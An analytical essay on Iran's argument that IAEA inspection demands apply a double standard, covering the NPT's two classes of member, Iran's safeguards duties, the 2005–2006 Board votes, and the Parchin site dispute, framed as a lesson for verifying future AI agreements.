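# Iran's double-standards argument against nuclear inspections, and what it means for verifying AI agreements

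## The inspection duties Iran accepted and the five claims it makes against them

Iran's double-standards argument is that international demands to inspect its nuclear programme are illegitimate because other states, above all Israel, escape comparable demands. Since 2003, Iranian officials have made versions of this argument against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the agency began investigating allegations of secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002. Iran has always described the programme as peaceful. The UN has since imposed sanctions, a 2015 deal has fallen apart, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear sites, in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026.

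An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would probably need inspectors too, and a state they suspected of breaking it could respond with much the same argument as Iran's. The strength of that argument depends first on what the state agreed to, and Iran accepted many inspection duties.

### The treaty and its two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, the year Iran ratified it. It divides its members into two classes. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

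Members of this second class promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. All parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Under Article IV, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and those with the technology agree to help share it.

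This inequality is written into the treaty, which Iran signed. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states must accept inspections, though all five nuclear-weapon states have since voluntarily let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants. The non-nuclear-weapon states cannot remove the distinction by vote, because an amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state. A country that built its bomb after the cut-off date can join only by giving the bomb up, as South Africa did.

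Article IV leaves unclear whether states have a right to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that fissions easily. It recognizes a right to "research, production and use" of nuclear energy so long as a state keeps its promise not to build weapons, but the treaty does not mention enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer, uranium for the core of a bomb. Iran reads the right as including enrichment, but American governments have often denied that it does.

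A party to the treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Iran has not done so. In November 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said that Iran remained in the treaty and had not suspended its obligations, according to a Persian-language report, Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). Iran is therefore making its argument as a member that still has duties under the treaty.

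### What Iran must declare and open

Iran's inspection duties are mostly set out in its safeguards agreement, which came into force on 15 May 1974, under the Shah. The IAEA drafts all such agreements from a single template, so the obligations in *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) closely resemble those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state.

The agreement applies to all uranium, thorium and plutonium in peaceful activities anywhere on Iranian territory or under Iranian control, once the material has passed the stage of mining and ore processing. Iran must keep accounts of this material. It had to send an opening inventory within about a month, and it must report each later change within thirty days of the end of the month in which it occurred. For every facility, Iran must supply design information, including the location, purpose, layout and path the material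 takes through the plant. If it has reason to believe that material has gone missing, or if a container or building has changed so that someone could remove material without authority, it must send a special report "without delay".

Inspectors then check the accounts through routine inspections, in which they compare reports with records, measure and sample the material, and use seals and cameras. They have access only to the records and to "strategic points" that Iran and the agency have agreed in advance. They give a day's notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's at most others, and may make some visits unannounced.

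Inspectors' time is also capped. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more. E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A stock of 100 kilograms at 60 per cent therefore counts as 36 effective kilograms (100 × 0.6²). The formula gives 180 days, so the maximum is 450.

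The IAEA may also seek a special inspection when it considers that what Iran has told it, together with what routine visits have shown, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. It can then ask for extra visits or for access to places outside the agreed list. The two sides must consult at once, and access to a new place requires Iran's agreement. If Iran refuses, either side can take the disagreement to the IAEA's governing body or to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. In an urgent case, the governing body can call on Iran to act immediately, without waiting for the arbitrators. The IAEA has hardly ever requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused the best-known request, made in 1993.

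Iran's negotiators also got real limits on intrusion, or rather the template's authors did:

- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial and industrial secrets.
- Iran can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and have inspectors read them there.
- It can reject individual inspectors, although repeated refusals that impede inspection go to the governing body.
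- Its officials may accompany inspectors so long as they do not delay them.
- If Iran concludes that "unusual circumstances" call for tighter limits on access, the two sides must promptly arrange a way for the agency to do its work within those limits.

None of these limits exempts a site because the armed forces own it. The agreement lets Iran withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, but only after telling the agency and agreeing on arrangements with it. No clause lets Iran suspend the agreement. It lasts as long as Iran is a party to the NPT, and both sides must consent to any amendment.

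### The Additional Protocol

The 1974 arrangement works less well on what a state has not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they were visiting, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state may decline the Protocol, but one that accepts it must also declare such things as centrifuge manufacture, uranium mines and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors get wider access, usually at a day's notice, including to places the state never declared. The state may insist on managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted routes, to protect secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are checking.

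IAEA's *Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards* records that Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and told the agency it was acting in accordance with the Protocol pending its formal entry into force. Iran's parliament never ratified it. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's governing body voted to report the country to the UN Security Council. It resumed in January 2016 under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 deal that exchanged limits on its nuclear programme for sanctions relief, and stopped again on 23 February 2021. Inspectors have had the wider powers for a little over seven years in total since 2003.

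In its letter announcing the second halt, which the IAEA (2021) passed on to its members, Iran said it was ending "voluntary transparency measures". That description is fair for the Protocol, which Iran had never ratified. But the list also included modified Code 3.1, a rule in the technical arrangements attached to the safeguards agreement. It requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, well before any nuclear material arrives. The technical arrangements can change only by agreement between Iran and the agency, so "voluntary" fits this rule much less well. In a joint statement to the IAEA in September 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States treated the rule as a legal obligation and the Protocol as something that resolutions have called on Iran to adopt (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

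### From a refused request to the Security Council

Suppose an inspector asks to see a workshop and Iran refuses. If the inspectors conclude that Iran has broken its agreement, they report to the Director General, who has been Rafael Grossi since 2019, and he must pass the report to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors.

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, with seats for each region, and the agency's full membership elects another 22 with regional balance in mind. Each member has one vote, there is no veto, and apart from the budget nearly everything passes by a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions are not counted, so a resolution can pass with fewer than half of the 35 members in favour. This weakens any claim by either side that the Board has spoken for the world.

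If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on this procedure, lists it as numbered steps and notes that the Board can take the last three together or one after another. Months or years can pass between a finding and a report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and in September 2026 the four Western governments were still asking the Board to complete the reporting step, which they called mandatory.

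The Board also has a second route, which requires less proof. Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, it can report Iran if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. The Board must first weigh how much assurance the existing checks provide and give Iran every reasonable chance to supply more, but it doesn't need evidence of a weapon or of missing material. A state that keeps inspectors out long enough can end up before the Security Council on that ground alone, whatever its reasons.

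Trevor Findlay notes in *Proliferation Alert!* (Belfer Center, 2015) that the IAEA has no agreed definition of non-compliance, and that states have preferred to leave the matter vague, partly because they might one day be accused themselves. By 2015 the agency's staff had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board declared six of them non-compliant (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria), but not Egypt or South Korea. There may have been good reasons for the difference. Still, those two cases are a better starting point than Israel for a critic looking for unequal treatment among parties to the same treaty, and Iranian officials mostly start with Israel.

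Findlay also insists that the Board "reports" a case to the Security Council rather than handing it over, so the IAEA keeps working on it. Only the Council can impose sanctions, and it may choose to do nothing. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Israel and the Non-Aligned Movement

Israel belongs to the IAEA but never joined the NPT. As a non-party, it has no duty under the treaty to accept inspections. Israeli governments neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, but almost all outside experts believe Israel has them. IAEA inspectors visit one research site, Soreq, under an older kind of agreement that covers only particular equipment and material. They have no access to the reactor at Dimona, where experts think Israel made the plutonium for its weapons.

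Iran most wants to persuade the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that grew out of the refusal of countries such as India, Egypt and Yugoslavia to join either Cold War bloc. Iran is a member and chaired it from 2012 to 2016. The Movement has almost no headquarters staff. The chair circulates a draft, members negotiate it, and the Movement issues the text once no member objects, either as a summit declaration or as a statement that the chair's ambassador in Vienna reads to the Board.

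This procedure makes a joint statement weaker evidence of what individual members think. Iran helps to draft the statements about Iran and can hold out against wording it dislikes, while members who doubt its case have little reason to fight over a paragraph. The Movement has no vote of its own on the Board. Its members vote individually, on their governments' instructions, and sometimes vote for resolutions that the joint statement a few hours earlier gave no hint of supporting. Votes are better evidence of who was convinced, though trade or American pressure may also influence a government's vote.

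### Five claims under one name

Iranian officials use "double standards" for at least five different complaints.

The unequal-rights claim is that the rules deny some states technology that others keep. In October 2026, Gholamhossein Darzi, an Iranian envoy at the UN, defended the right to nuclear energy and accused the IAEA and the Security Council of "blatant hypocrisy", according to *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster.

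The non-party claim is that nobody should press a party to the NPT while a nuclear-armed non-party goes uninspected. Baqaei said Israel's absence from the treaty must not serve as a "permanent shield" (translated from Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026)).

The sovereignty claim is that inspectors may enter military and other sites only as far as the state has agreed. In a note carried by Iran's official news agency, IRNA (2014), the government argued that IAEA requests based on resolutions it did not accept were "not justifiable".

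The evidence claim is that a demand is void because it rests on intelligence from a hostile state, usually Israel. Iran also accuses IAEA staff of bending to Western governments. A blogger who describes himself as a long-standing staff member and consultant of the IAEA's safeguards department reproduced two official Iranian statements from mid-2025. He rejected the charge against the staff but conceded that some of Iran's points "ring true" (Soldier of the Pen, 2025).

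The attack claim, the newest of the five in its present form, is that the IAEA cannot demand inspection of bombed sites when it did not condemn the bombing. Webindia123's *IAEA cannot demand inspections of Iranian nuclear sites without condemning US-Israeli strikes* (2026) quotes Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, as saying that as long as the agency will not condemn the bombing, "it cannot demand inspections of facilities that are under threat".

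An answer to one of these claims can leave another unanswered. The sovereignty claim is mainly about law. It can be settled, at least in principle, by reading what Iran signed, and the agreement provides for arbitrators if its meaning is disputed. The unequal-rights claim is mostly about fairness. Replying that Iran signed is legally correct, but it doesn't address the complaint that the nuclear-weapon states have been slow to keep their side of the bargain.

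The evidence claim is largely a dispute about facts, though it looks like a legal one. Under the Statute, every IAEA member should pass on information that it judges helpful to the agency, and Israel is a member. That provision does not disqualify information because of who sent it. The remaining questions are whether the documents are genuine and whether inspectors have checked them against other evidence, such as samples they took themselves. Those questions can only be judged case by case.

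Iran's claim about the attacks depends largely on practical concerns. Inspectors may be unable to enter a collapsed tunnel safely, and a government at war may fear that details it gives them will help someone aim the next strike. These are reasons to argue about the timing and method of inspections, and Iran can raise them under the provision for "unusual circumstances". But the safeguards agreement does not make access conditional on a condemnation of the attacks.

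Asked about double standards in November 2026, Grossi replied that there were none, because Israel is not a party to the NPT. He said there would be a double standard if Israel were a party and he treated it differently from Iran. Baqaei answered that this confused formal legal status with impartiality. According to Europa Press, he then complained that Grossi had condemned attacks around the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, but after the strikes on Iran had said only that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. Grossi's defence rested entirely on Israel's position outside the treaty, which has no bearing on this second complaint.

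## The first referral to the Security Council, 2003–2006

The dispute began with work that Iran had not told the IAEA about. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, visited Natanz on 21 February 2003. Inspectors later took samples at the pilot plant and found particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, which the plant could not have made. Iran said the particles had come in on used centrifuge parts that foreign middlemen had supplied in place of new ones.

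In a long paper for the agency's members, *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2005), Iran argued that it had no duty to announce Natanz earlier, because the rules then in force required design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant. That is correct, so building Natanz in secret was not a breach. Iran could also cite Britain's representative on the Board, who had said in March 2003 that Iran would have owed earlier notice if it had accepted the newer rules sooner.

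In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without declaring it, fed uranium gas into centrifuges at a Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002, tried enriching uranium with lasers, and separated a small amount of plutonium. The safeguards agreement required Iran to report all of this. Iran's paper does not deny the experiments but stresses how small they were, citing 57 kilograms of uranium concentrate over 26 years, some of it for student theses, and about 200 milligrams of plutonium. Under the agreement, a state can get an exemption for small quantities only if it requests one.

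Iran at first responded with concessions. In October 2003 it promised Britain, France and Germany, negotiating as the EU-3, to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. By Iran's count, inspectors spent over 1,300 person-days in the country over the next two years and made more than 20 visits under the Protocol, many at two hours' notice or less. They also entered military sites at Kolahdouz and Lavisan-Shian, where their samples showed no nuclear material.

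ElBaradei still could not say whether any of the work had served a weapons programme, and in September 2005 he told the Board that his legal authority to investigate that question was limited. He asked Iran for access to individuals, purchasing records, equipment with both civilian and military uses, research sites and certain military-owned workshops. The Board conceded in its resolution of 24 September that these requests went beyond both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol (IAEA, 2005).

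### "Nuclear apartheid"

By August 2005 the talks with the EU-3 had stalled, and Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium concentrate into the gas used in centrifuges. This broke a promise to the Europeans. It did not break any safeguards rule, because Iran had declared the plant in 2000 and inspectors were monitoring it.

Sirous Nasseri, an Iranian negotiator, used the double-standards argument to draw attention away from Iran's years of secrecy. Mehr News Agency's *Iran's Statement at IAEA Emergency Meeting* (2005) records his speech to the Board on 9 August. Speaking as a fellow member of the Non-Aligned Movement, he said that the movement's NPT members did not rely on nuclear weapons for their security. He said that states that did rely on them had taken on a "self-assigned role" of denying Iran its rights, and were using export controls against many other developing countries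 too. About the secrecy, he said only that Iran, denied technology, had relied on its own efforts "with precaution on full transparency". He came close to admitting the secrecy but blamed it on the countries that had refused to sell Iran the technology.

On 11 August the Board called on Iran to stop the plant again. In his reply (Iran 2005), Nasseri asked why the Board worried about a monitored plant when there were "so many unsafeguarded facilities" elsewhere, "particularly in our region". He also pointed to non-nuclear-weapon states that held tons of separated plutonium. He said people usually answered that those countries had good safeguards records, but he countered that nobody had ever cut them off from nuclear technology.

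Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's new president, took the complaint to the UN General Assembly on 17 September. In *President of the Islamic Republic of Iran Dr. Mahmood Ahmadinejad speech*, Ahmadinejad (2005) accused powerful states of trying to impose "a nuclear apartheid" that would divide the world into "light and dark countries". He called nuclear energy without control of the fuel cycle "an empty proposition". He wanted the Assembly to study disarmament, investigate how Israel had obtained material for its weapons, and have the IAEA name the countries that had obstructed Article IV. He also offered foreign companies and governments a share in enrichment on Iranian soil. He described the programme as "fully safeguarded" and did not mention the unreported experiments in the nuclear part of the speech.

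India had used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" before Ahmadinejad did. The Observer Research Foundation (2005), an Indian think tank, recalled that India had once applied it to the NPT itself, and Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, used it in the title of a 1998 essay defending India's nuclear tests. But India objected to a treaty that let five countries keep the bomb, and had refused to sign it. Iran had signed, and Ahmadinejad objected to a further division that the treaty does not contain, between non-nuclear-weapon states that may enrich uranium and those that may not.

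### How far the treaty supports Iran

Iran had substantial grounds for alleging a double standard. Article IV promises peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, all non-nuclear-weapon states, were enriching uranium in 2005 without objection from the Board. In Iran Watch's *Joint Press Conference with Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006), the American secretary of state largely conceded the point when she said Iran could have nuclear power but not enrichment, "because no one trusts them with that very important technology". Many governments shared that judgement, but Article IV does not make trust a condition.

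Other states had also let Iran down as suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's promise to share technology. Iran recalled in its September paper that it had bought a tenth of a French enrichment plant and lent the company a billion dollars, yet received no uranium. The United States did not deliver reactor fuel for which Iran had paid two million dollars, and it kept the money. In 1983 it also blocked IAEA help with uranium processing. *More on Rademaker, India and Iran*, by the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2007), quotes a former American official who told a trade newsletter, "We stopped that in its tracks." Washington later persuaded Argentina and China to drop their own deals with Iran.

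Iran also accused the nuclear-weapon states of violating their duty under Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. At the time, two of them were developing new types of weapon. Because the treaty was a bargain, states that interpret their own obligations loosely are in a weak position to insist that Iran do more than the treaty requires of it.

In September 2005, the IAEA Board deplored Iran's failure to resume the full suspension of enrichment, which the Board had itself described as "voluntary" and not legally binding. It also urged Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol promptly and to reconsider a heavy-water reactor. Iran objected in a letter that the IAEA circulated in French as *Communication datée du 4 novembre 2005 reçue de la mission permanente* (IAEA, 2005). It argued that no state can be obliged to ratify a treaty and that inspectors had recorded no failure at the reactor.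 It also cited a Non-Aligned Movement statement from that September to support its view that the agency could gain new legal powers only through negotiation and consensus among its members.

All this is a fair case against the demand to stop enriching, but not against the finding of non-compliance. The right in Article IV applies "in conformity with Articles I and II", and Article II is the promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Other governments can check that promise only if a state accounts for its nuclear material, as Japan and Germany do when they report the uranium they enrich.

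The Board's finding concerned Iran's failures to report uranium and declare sites, as described in ElBaradei's November 2003 report. The preamble of the same resolution recalled the Article IV right. Iran may have concealed these activities because it feared that Washington would scare off its suppliers, as Washington had before, but the safeguards agreement makes no exception for such fears. Nor does the NPT make inspections depend on progress in disarmament. Nasseri was wrong to claim that the Board could go to the Security Council only after proving diversion to a forbidden use, since the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance.

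Security Council Report (2006), a research group that follows the Council, wrote that Iran's failures consisted essentially of refusing to suspend enrichment and to ratify the Protocol. That is close to Iran's own version, but the resolution contradicts it by listing suspension and ratification in a separate paragraph, among the things the Board "urges". The timing does give Iran's version some support. The legal basis for the finding was unreported work that the Board had known about for almost two years, but the Board made the finding only after Isfahan restarted.

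### Two votes and India's reasons

The Board made its decisions on Iran by consensus until 24 September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006, after Iran had resumed work on centrifuges, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report it. The table uses the tallies in IAEA (2005) and IAEA (2006) and lists members of the Non-Aligned Movement separately.

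| | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For, Non-Aligned | Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru, Singapore | Colombia, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, India, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Yemen |
| For, others | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden, United States | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, Greece, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, Sweden, United States |
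| Against (all Non-Aligned) | Venezuela | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| Abstained, Non-Aligned | Algeria, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam, Yemen | Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya, South Africa |
| Abstained, others | Brazil, China, Mexico, Russia | None |

Five of the 14 Non-Aligned members on the Board voted yes in September, and eight of 16 did in February. Nine Non-Aligned members sat on the Board for both votes, and only Sri Lanka and Yemen changed their position, both from abstaining to yes.

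Iran and many Indians found India's vote the hardest to explain. In the Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), the government said that a finding of non-compliance was "not justified", given Iran's progress in correcting its breaches. It then voted for the resolution that made the finding. It said it did so because the resolution kept the matter inside the IAEA for the moment and left time for talks.

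The other likely reason is the nuclear deal that India and the United States had announced in July 2005, which would open civilian nuclear trade to India although it had never joined the NPT. The deal needed Congress's approval. *A revealing transcript* (Varadarajan, 2005) reproduces excerpts from a House hearing on 8 September at which Tom Lantos, a senior Democrat, said that without reciprocity over Iran "India will get very little help from the Congress". After the vote, Lantos said the offer had changed India's mind, according to Dawn's *US offer changed India's Iran policy* (2005). American officials described their approach as "gentle persuasion". According to Rediff, this included telephone calls in which Rice and her deputy Nicholas Burns made clear that Congress would probably reject the deal if India voted the other way.

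India denied any link. "Nothing could be further from the truth," its spokesman said in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Briefing by MEA Official Spokesperson on Draft Resolution on Iran in IAEA* (2005). The government later told the Parliament of India that it was also worried about proliferation in its wider neighbourhood, a reasonable concern given that it borders Pakistan. But according to Varadarajan, who was in the room and strongly opposed the votes, Stephen Rademaker, who had run non-proliferation policy at the State Department, told an audience in Delhi in February 2007 that India's two votes "were coerced". A former American ambassador said Varadarajan had misquoted Rademaker. Even without that remark, the congressional record and the officials' own description of the calls are good evidence of pressure.

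India's vote is therefore weak evidence of whether Iran's argument had persuaded it, since the government had publicly accepted much of Iran's legal case and voted against Iran anyway. The deal behind the vote also gave Iran a better example of unequal treatment than most of those in its speeches. The United States was offering nuclear trade to a country that had stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons, while insisting that Iran, a member, give up enrichment.

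### Egypt's clause

Russia and China changed their position before the second vote. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* says that on 30 January 2006 they agreed to support reporting Iran to the Council if it took no action until after the Board's March meeting. Egypt, which had joined the Board since September, wanted Israel addressed.

The draft of 2 February, which appears in RFE/RL's *Iran*, did not mention the Middle East. Egypt then asked for a reference to a region free of nuclear weapons, a goal that NPT members had endorsed in 1995 and that everyone understood to mean Israel. The argument delayed the vote by a day. Melman (2006) reported in *Israel Displeased With IAEA* that Rice rejected a version on the Friday night and that foreign ministers joined the haggling. Britain, France and Germany supported Egypt. An American delegate told Melman that they did so partly to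 calm Muslim anger over the Danish cartoons of Muhammad.

The Americans badly wanted Egypt's vote because, according to Keinon, a Jerusalem Post journalist, they hoped to show that Arab governments also opposed a nuclear-armed Iran. They finally agreed to replace a reference to nuclear weapons with "weapons of mass destruction" because the broader term no longer singled out Israel, a diplomat explained in DW's *IAEA Overwhelmingly Votes to Send Iran to UN Security Council* (2006). It could also cover Syria's suspected chemical weapons.

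The final text, in RFE/RL's *Iran* (2006), therefore has a new line in the preamble, in which the Board recognises that solving the Iranian issue would help bring about "a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction". The line does not require Israel to do anything. It also treats a settlement with Iran as a step towards dealing with the region's other weapons, whereas Iran was asking why inspectors did not start with Israel.

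The demands on Iran barely changed. The Board still called for suspension, ratification of the Protocol and access to people, papers and military-owned workshops. The other changes were mostly in tone. The statement that the Board "lacks confidence" in Iran's intentions became "there is a lack of confidence", and the Board added that confidence-building measures were voluntary and not legally binding. In *MEA Official Spokesperson response to questions on India's vote* (2006), India's Ministry of External Affairs cited the non-aligned amendments as a reason to support the text.

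Israel's delegate complained about the line, but Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's atomic energy commission, told Keinon that it had no "practical or operative significance". The Security Council later affirmed the language in a 2007 resolution on Iran, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The line had probably made the difference to Egypt's vote in 2006. When another Board resolution on Iran came up in November 2009, Egypt refused to vote for it and complained that the text should have referred clearly to Israel's nuclear capabilities, The Hindu reported.

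Egypt could also tell people at home that it had not sent Iran to the Security Council. At the press conference with Rice later that month, Egypt's foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, said that the Board's decision was "not a referral". Rice said, "In fact, it is," and Aboul Gheit replied that they differed on that point.

### The Non-Aligned Movement's position and Iran's response

Not all the governments that declined to support the resolutions accepted Iran's argument. Venezuela came closest, with its delegate accusing the nuclear powers of seeking a monopoly on nuclear energy, as The Militant reported after the February vote. South Africa abstained both times. Its president, Thabo Mbeki, spoke after Ahmadinejad in September 2005 and called for new negotiations within the NPT and with the IAEA's full participation, but according to DW's *Iran Makes Nuke Partnership Offer at UN*, he did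 not mention the Iranian proposals.

As a group, the Non-Aligned Movement sounded much friendlier to Iran. Its ministers issued a statement on the Iranian case at Putrajaya, Malaysia, in May 2006. They affirmed every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy and to its own fuel-cycle choices. They distinguished legal obligations from voluntary confidence-building measures, which was Iran's best point, and said the issue belonged with the IAEA. They also demanded that Israel join the NPT and open its facilities to inspection.

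Heads of state took much the same position at their Havana summit in September. Days later a delegate read out a paragraph of their document at the IAEA's General Conference, and the text is in the IAEA's record of the meeting. In that paragraph, the leaders called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, credited Iran with proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1974, and singled out Israel.

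Eight of the governments that had voted to report Iran in February belonged to the Movement that issued these texts. Their votes only partly conflicted with the texts, because the ministers at Putrajaya did not dispute the finding of non-compliance, and they encouraged Iran to cooperate fully with the agency and settle the outstanding questions. The Movement supported Iran's right to enrich and its complaint about Israel, but it did not support keeping inspectors out.

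The Board had asked Iran for more than the Protocol allowed, but by the time the ministers met, inspectors had already lost much of the access they had under it. Four days after the September vote, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) had warned that Iran would stop applying the Protocol if the Board insisted on its resolution. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated the threat on 2 February 2006. Iran was entitled to stop because it had never ratified the Protocol. Its letter saying it would do so reached the agency on 6 February.

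Iran also told the agency to take down any seals and cameras that the 1974 agreement did not require. According to Kerr's chronology, Iran fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February. Inspectors removed those seals and cameras the next day.

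## The Parchin military site, 2005–2015

In 2005, while still applying the Additional Protocol, Iran twice let inspectors into Parchin, a large military complex south-east of Tehran where the armed forces make explosives and munitions. The inspectors chose a few buildings to visit in January and others in November. They saw nothing unusual, and their samples showed no nuclear material. They did not visit the building that Iran later refused to show them, because they did not yet know about it.

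The agency came to suspect that this building had held a chamber for testing part of a nuclear weapon. In an implosion bomb, conventional explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Designers check that the squeeze is even by replacing the core with a dense substitute and recording the explosion with high-speed instruments. They call this a hydrodynamic test, because metal under that much pressure flows like a liquid. The substitute can be natural uranium or another metal, such as tungsten, so a test may or may not leave uranium behind. In a report that the United Nations (2015) circulated to the Security Council, the IAEA described such experiments as "strong indicators of possible nuclear weapon development".

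According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), satellite images and information from member states indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000, put up a building around it, and used the building until late 2003. The cylinder could contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of explosive, and it matched a design in the publications of a "foreign expert" who had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme. Iran agreed that the expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001, but said he was working on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions. Nanodiamond work might have been an innocent reason to have a chamber at Parchin, but Iran did not claim this and said the building had only ever stored chemicals for making explosives.

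Such tests do not always need a chamber. SIPRI (2016), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the agency had alleged other explosive tests at Marivan, about 500 kilometres away, but had not claimed that Iran used a chamber for them.

### Refusals and clearance work

The agency first asked to see the building in February 2012, and Iran refused. Iran regarded Parchin as a conventional military site where it owed no access, and said a visit would have to wait until the two sides had agreed on a plan for addressing all the agency's questions about weapons work. They held ten rounds of talks on the plan between January 2012 and May 2013 without agreeing on one.

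Meanwhile, according to the IAEA, commercial satellite images taken after the first request appeared to show workers shrouding the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls, and removing and replacing part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of it. Workers also demolished five other structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area. Iran called this ordinary construction. The timing makes that hard to believe, though satellite images cannot show what, if anything, the workers were getting rid of.

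### Whether the safeguards agreement reached Parchin

Iran based its refusal on the sovereignty claim, which the American law professor Daniel Joyner defended more carefully than Iranian officials usually did. In *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), he began with Article 2 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which requires the IAEA to see that safeguards cover "all" nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, but only "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". The terms that follow mostly concern bookkeeping. Joyner concluded that the agency may check whether a declaration is correct but has no general power to look for things missing from it. If it had that power, he argued, governments would not have needed to create the Additional Protocol.

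His argument is stronger when he applies it to Parchin. Joyner (2013), in *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, pointed out that even Iran's accusers alleged only tests with conventional explosives there, not the presence of nuclear material. The agency can seek a special inspection only when it needs one to do its job under the agreement, which is to keep track of nuclear material. On his reading, the agency therefore had no grounds to request a special inspection of Parchin.

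The drafting record counts against the general argument. Laura Rockwood, who spent almost three decades in the agency's legal office, wrote in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that when governments negotiated the template for these agreements in 1970 and 1971, one of them proposed that inspection should be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state". The drafters rejected the proposal. Joyner (2014), in *A Response to Laura Rockwood*, did not address this. He relied instead on the agency's practice before 1991, when, according to its official history, inspectors mostly audited what states had reported. Rockwood agrees that they did, but says their reasons were practical and that the law allowed them to do more.

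Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, noted an odd consequence of Joyner's reading in *IAEA Legal Standards* (2012). If safeguards apply only to what Iran declares, Iran broke no rule when it secretly separated plutonium and enriched uranium with lasers. Article 19 also counts against Joyner, because it covers material "required to be safeguarded", a broader category than declared material. In 2013 Joyner tied special inspections to declared material, but by 2014 he accepted that the agency could use them to raise questions about undeclared material.

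The text therefore establishes that the agency may ask whether Iran has left something out. On the Additional Protocol, Rockwood responds that the older agreement created the duty to check completeness but provided few tools for doing so, and that the Protocol added more. Joyner called that distinction illusory. He has a point in practice, since an inspector who may question a declaration but cannot enter a building is not much better off than one who may not question it.

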